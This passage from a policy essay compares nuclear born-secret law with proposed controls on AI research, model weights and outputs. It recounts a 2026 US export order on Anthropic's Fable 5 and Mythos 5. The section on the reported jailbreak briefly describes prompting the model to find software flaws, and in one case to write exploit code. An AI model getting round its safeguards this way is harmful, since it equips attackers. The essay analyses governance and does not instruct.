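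The Act is a weaker precedent for the draft treaty than the treaty's supporters suggest, because it mostly controls what people do with information they already have. A physicist who works out a weapon principle at home does not commit a crime just by having the result, whereas the treaty would make comparable AI research itself illegal. The treaty would also restrict general methods of improving AI, whatever people used them for, while most Restricted Data concerns one kind of weapon and its materials.

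The Atomic Energy Commission could only narrow the secret category, but the Research Controls division could also widen its definitions. Scher and colleagues want this flexibility because a new approach to AI might need far less computing than current ones. But a project that was lawful when a scientist started it could be prohibited a year later.

Each country would need an agency to penalise violations and to receive reports from people who made a restricted discovery by accident. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors from the United States and China inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies had about 5,000 technical staff. That is few enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field. In the United States, such a ban would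 also have to comply with the First Amendment, and Mark and Scher doubted that it could.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance with such restrictions. Some, such as rewards for whistleblowers, could start quickly. Others, such as software that would check a company's code for violations without revealing its trade secrets, need years of development. Scher warns that a government could misuse some of these methods to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

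The controls are weakest against small experiments. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett, which found that about half the innovations used in two well-known models were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would allow a group up to 16 unmonitored H100s, and half of those would be enough for this kind of work.

But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually want a bigger cluster. Inspectors could check the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder to benefit from a secret discovery. Secret data centres would escape these inspections, and Scher considers them the most difficult problem. They would become more dangerous if AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need computers but few skilled people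 who might reveal it.

A ban could still slow the field even if some people defied it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold fall in computing needs would take about 42 years at the 10 percent level, instead of four. Assuming a proportional slowdown is optimistic, since the people who defied a ban might be unusually able or have a government behind them.

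### Weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, would not restrict most research. It compares advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction and borrows the idea of nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous technology from terrorists and hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their weights from theft, and developers would not publish the weights of models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

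This approach depends on testing what a model can do, and test results vary with how thorough the testers are. A legislature would also have to decide how to treat untested models. It could presume that their weights are restricted until an official clears them, as Part 1045 does with new nuclear information, or it could leave developers free to release them until an official objects. A presumption of secrecy would prevent careless releases but delay many harmless models. Exempting models trained with little computing power would reduce the delays, though the exemption would need regular revision as algorithms improved.

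In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put some model weights under export control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the rule exempted open-weight models from its licensing requirement because nobody can contain a file after publication. The exemption makes sense for files that are already public, but it also left developers free to decide whether to publish new ones, a decision that a born-secret rule would take from them.

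Even a strict rule on release would not stop theft, and Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. A competitor abroad could also publish a similar model. In *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, Forrest (2026), a lawyer and former federal judge, expects other developers to match the most capable models fairly soon, as they have in the past. A rule on weights would therefore delay the spread of capable models, and its value would depend on how long the delay lasted and what governments and companies did with the time.

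### Outputs

Someone abroad can benefit from a model by asking it questions, without holding its weights. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers some of the answers. The State Department controls technical data about weapons, and the Commerce Department controls information about civilian technology with military uses. Both sets of rules define the information by what it helps people make or operate, so they apply whether an engineer or a model wrote it. In this respect they resemble the born-secret rule.

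The Law Reform Institute tested the argument with an expert who had done this kind of classification work for the State Department. They asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category, although the testers did not try to trick them. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test is better evidence that the law may cover such answers than that the answers are dangerous.

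The exporter of the information is harder to identify. The foreign user is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the exporter must be the company that runs the model. Civil penalties for export violations do not require proof of fault, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

Export rules are more sensitive to context than the born-secret rule, because they exempt published information. Just Security argues that this exemption will not protect every answer a model gives. The model may combine scattered public facts into something new, some of its sources may not meet the government's definition of published, and an answer given to one person is not a publication. The argument about scattered facts resembles the doctrine of compilation and has the same weakness, because almost any useful answer combines facts from several places.

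Whether a transfer needs a licence also depends on the recipient's nationality. A transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while the same transfer to a South African in the United States may need one. A company cannot easily find out who its users are, and an expert can take hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled. If a model gave a million technical answers a day and each took two hours to classify, the company would need 250,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

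Automatic filters are the only realistic alternative, and they make mistakes. If a company blocked everything that might be controlled, its model would be useless to many engineers and students. Just Security therefore recommends that the government focus on the most dangerous technologies and consider whether foreign models already provide the same information. For the companies' foreign employees, it suggests the methods that universities and defence firms use, such as keeping logs and screening staff.

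A filter for nuclear weapons would be easier to run than one for all of export law. Anthropic's nuclear classifier covers a single subject and can treat Americans and foreigners alike. A control on outputs could therefore cover a narrow subject and apply to every recipient, as the born-secret rule does, without making any file secret. It would still fail for open-weight models, because users could run them without the filter.

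### The order of 12 June 2026

The American government has restricted access to particular models once, for 18 days. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access to selected organisations that could use the model to repair their own systems. On 9 June it released two newer versions. Mythos 5 went to trusted organisations for defensive work, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

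On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a government licence before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

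Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm also warned businesses to check for indirect use, because their sales software or automated agents might be sending requests to Fable 5 without staff knowing.

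### The reported jailbreak

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws.

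Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit reproduced it. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that the jailbreak was more serious and reached the abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Anthropic denies that it exposed any ability unique to Mythos. The government's account gives little detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He added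 that the technical assessments came from the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the jailbreak alone called for a worldwide order.

The government may have had another reason for the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials worried about Mythos reaching partners with close links to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern would explain an order about foreigners better than the jailbreak does, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and the government has not confirmed it.

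### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department can privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter that Bloomberg published on 16 June cites a rule on military intelligence and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Before it was published, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had suggested that the order relied on the department's power over exports that might help develop weapons of mass destruction.

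Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the military-intelligence rule an odd choice. The rule concerns users connected with specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to all foreign nationals. The letter also did not identify a military-intelligence use for either model.

Another legal problem with the order was that Anthropic hadn't sent anybody the models. American export law treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". But a person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access alone to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

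The government's best reply is that access makes distillation possible, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this to its models. Harvard Law Review answers that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access a release. The government's argument is stronger against a laboratory that sends millions of questions than against a tourist who wants help with a spreadsheet, but the order covered both.

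Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might be controlled technology, which is close to Just Security's argument about outputs. This approach would avoid the question of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled information that they might supply.

On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington. It argued that cloud access to a model is not a release, and that the law protects Fable 5 and its answers as informational materials. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide, much as the dismissal of the *Progressive* case did in 1979.

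### Changes and withdrawal

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees. On 30 June he wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists the order as revoked.

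Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. Its drawback is that it also interrupts harmless programming work more often, and Anthropic itself says the blocked behaviour was routine defensive work.

The company also promised to give officials early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply staff and computing for government research. It began drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much a technique lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes and how easily others could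 discover it. Part 1045 similarly requires officials to consider what knowledgeable people could already find out.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is awkward because the President's executive order that month had set up only a voluntary review and said it did not create a compulsory licence. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. In 1980 an Energy Department lawyer conceded that the threat of using the Atomic Energy Act might matter more than the Act itself, and the threat of using export law may now affect AI companies in a similar way.

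### The order compared with born secrecy

| | Born-secret rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any information that fits a definition in a statute | Two named models from one company |
| When it starts | When the information comes into existence | When the company received a letter |
| Whom it keeps out | Everyone without authorisation, including Americans | Foreign nationals, though in practice every user lost access |
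| Where people can read it | A public statute and regulation, with secret guides for details | A private letter that a news agency obtained |
| Reasons for a decision | Published criteria | None in the letter |
| How it ends | Formal declassification | A letter of withdrawal, 18 days later |

The letter named the models it covered, which avoided the vagueness of "all data concerning" a subject. Anthropic knew exactly which products it had to restrict, and its other models stayed in service. Its competitors, however, could not tell what would bring them a similar letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

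The order also involved fewer officials than a normal export decision. Kessler said that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, did not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Commerce could therefore act three days after the release, without anyone outside the department having to agree that the danger was real or that foreigners were its source.

In some ways the order resembled patent secrecy more than nuclear secrecy. Like the 1978 order on George Davida's cipher device, it was individual, unexplained and brief. But its effects were much wider, because Davida's device had no customers, while Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to its model.

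Commerce could easily reverse its decision because Anthropic had kept the weights. The company could switch the models off in an evening, put a new classifier in front of Fable 5 and switch them on again. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had copies by the 12th. The order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more, but it couldn't have changed or shut down the existing copies. Forrest likewise says that government action after a release may not work for open-source models.

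Keeping the weights therefore lets officials correct both kinds of mistake. They can still act on a danger they find late, and they can restore access to a harmless model they restricted. But it also lets one company, and any government able to pressure it, take a tool away from everybody at once. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated to find themselves depending on decisions made in Washington.

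### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think that controls on models are mostly in the wrong place. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their best-known example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into giving up a password. A model can write the email, but the text may be indistinguishable from honest marketing. The harm comes from the link or attachment, which may never pass through the model.

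They conclude that the main defences belong downstream, where someone tries to do harm. Email services can filter messages, browsers can warn about dangerous websites, and companies can repair their software. They compare seeking a model that nobody can misuse to seeking a computer that nobody can misuse. They also argue against nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), because they think it would be hard to enforce as more people learn to train capable models and would leave society dependent on a few companies whose safeguards might all fail.

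Their argument is nearly the opposite of the born-secret rule, which ignores who has the information and what they want it for. The June jailbreak partly supports them. A request to find the flaws in a program can come from its owner or from a thief, and the words may be identical. Anthropic's new classifier blocks some of the owners too. Reddie, who is otherwise wary of asking companies to police their users, also thinks that the most important risks come from the use of AI and that regulators are moving toward a focus on use.

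Supporters of controls reply that nobody can recall a released model, although people can repair a downstream defence. If a danger appears six months after a company publishes weights, every defence has to be ready for everyone who kept a copy. Scher and colleagues add that defenders may be too slow even where they would eventually succeed. For example, engineers might in time secure all critical software against AI-assisted attacks, but attackers could have the necessary models first. Scher and colleagues also think an adequate defence against some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may never be practical.

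They can also reply that phishing is an unusually favourable example. A phishing email has to pass through the victim's inbox, where a filter can catch it. A student, a soldier or a terrorist can learn equally well from a model's explanation of how to make a weapon, and the terrorist may not meet another barrier for months. The explanation is dangerous in almost any context where somebody intends to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor would fairly ask how much the model adds to what the person could learn from a library, but that needs testing for each subject.

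The strength of the downstream argument therefore depends on what barriers remain. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model for some crime. The developer's safeguards stop 60 percent of them, and a downstream defence stops 90 percent of the rest, so 40 succeed. If the developer publishes the weights and its safeguards no longer work, 100 succeed. Without the downstream defence, 400 succeed if the safeguards work and 1,000 if they don't. Publication therefore adds 60 successful crimes when there is a downstream defence and 600 when there isn't.

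The figures are invented, but real subjects differ in much the same way. The downstream defence is strong for nuclear weapons because the material is scarce. It is weaker for biological weapons, and against software attacks it is limited by how quickly the slowest organisation installs a patch.
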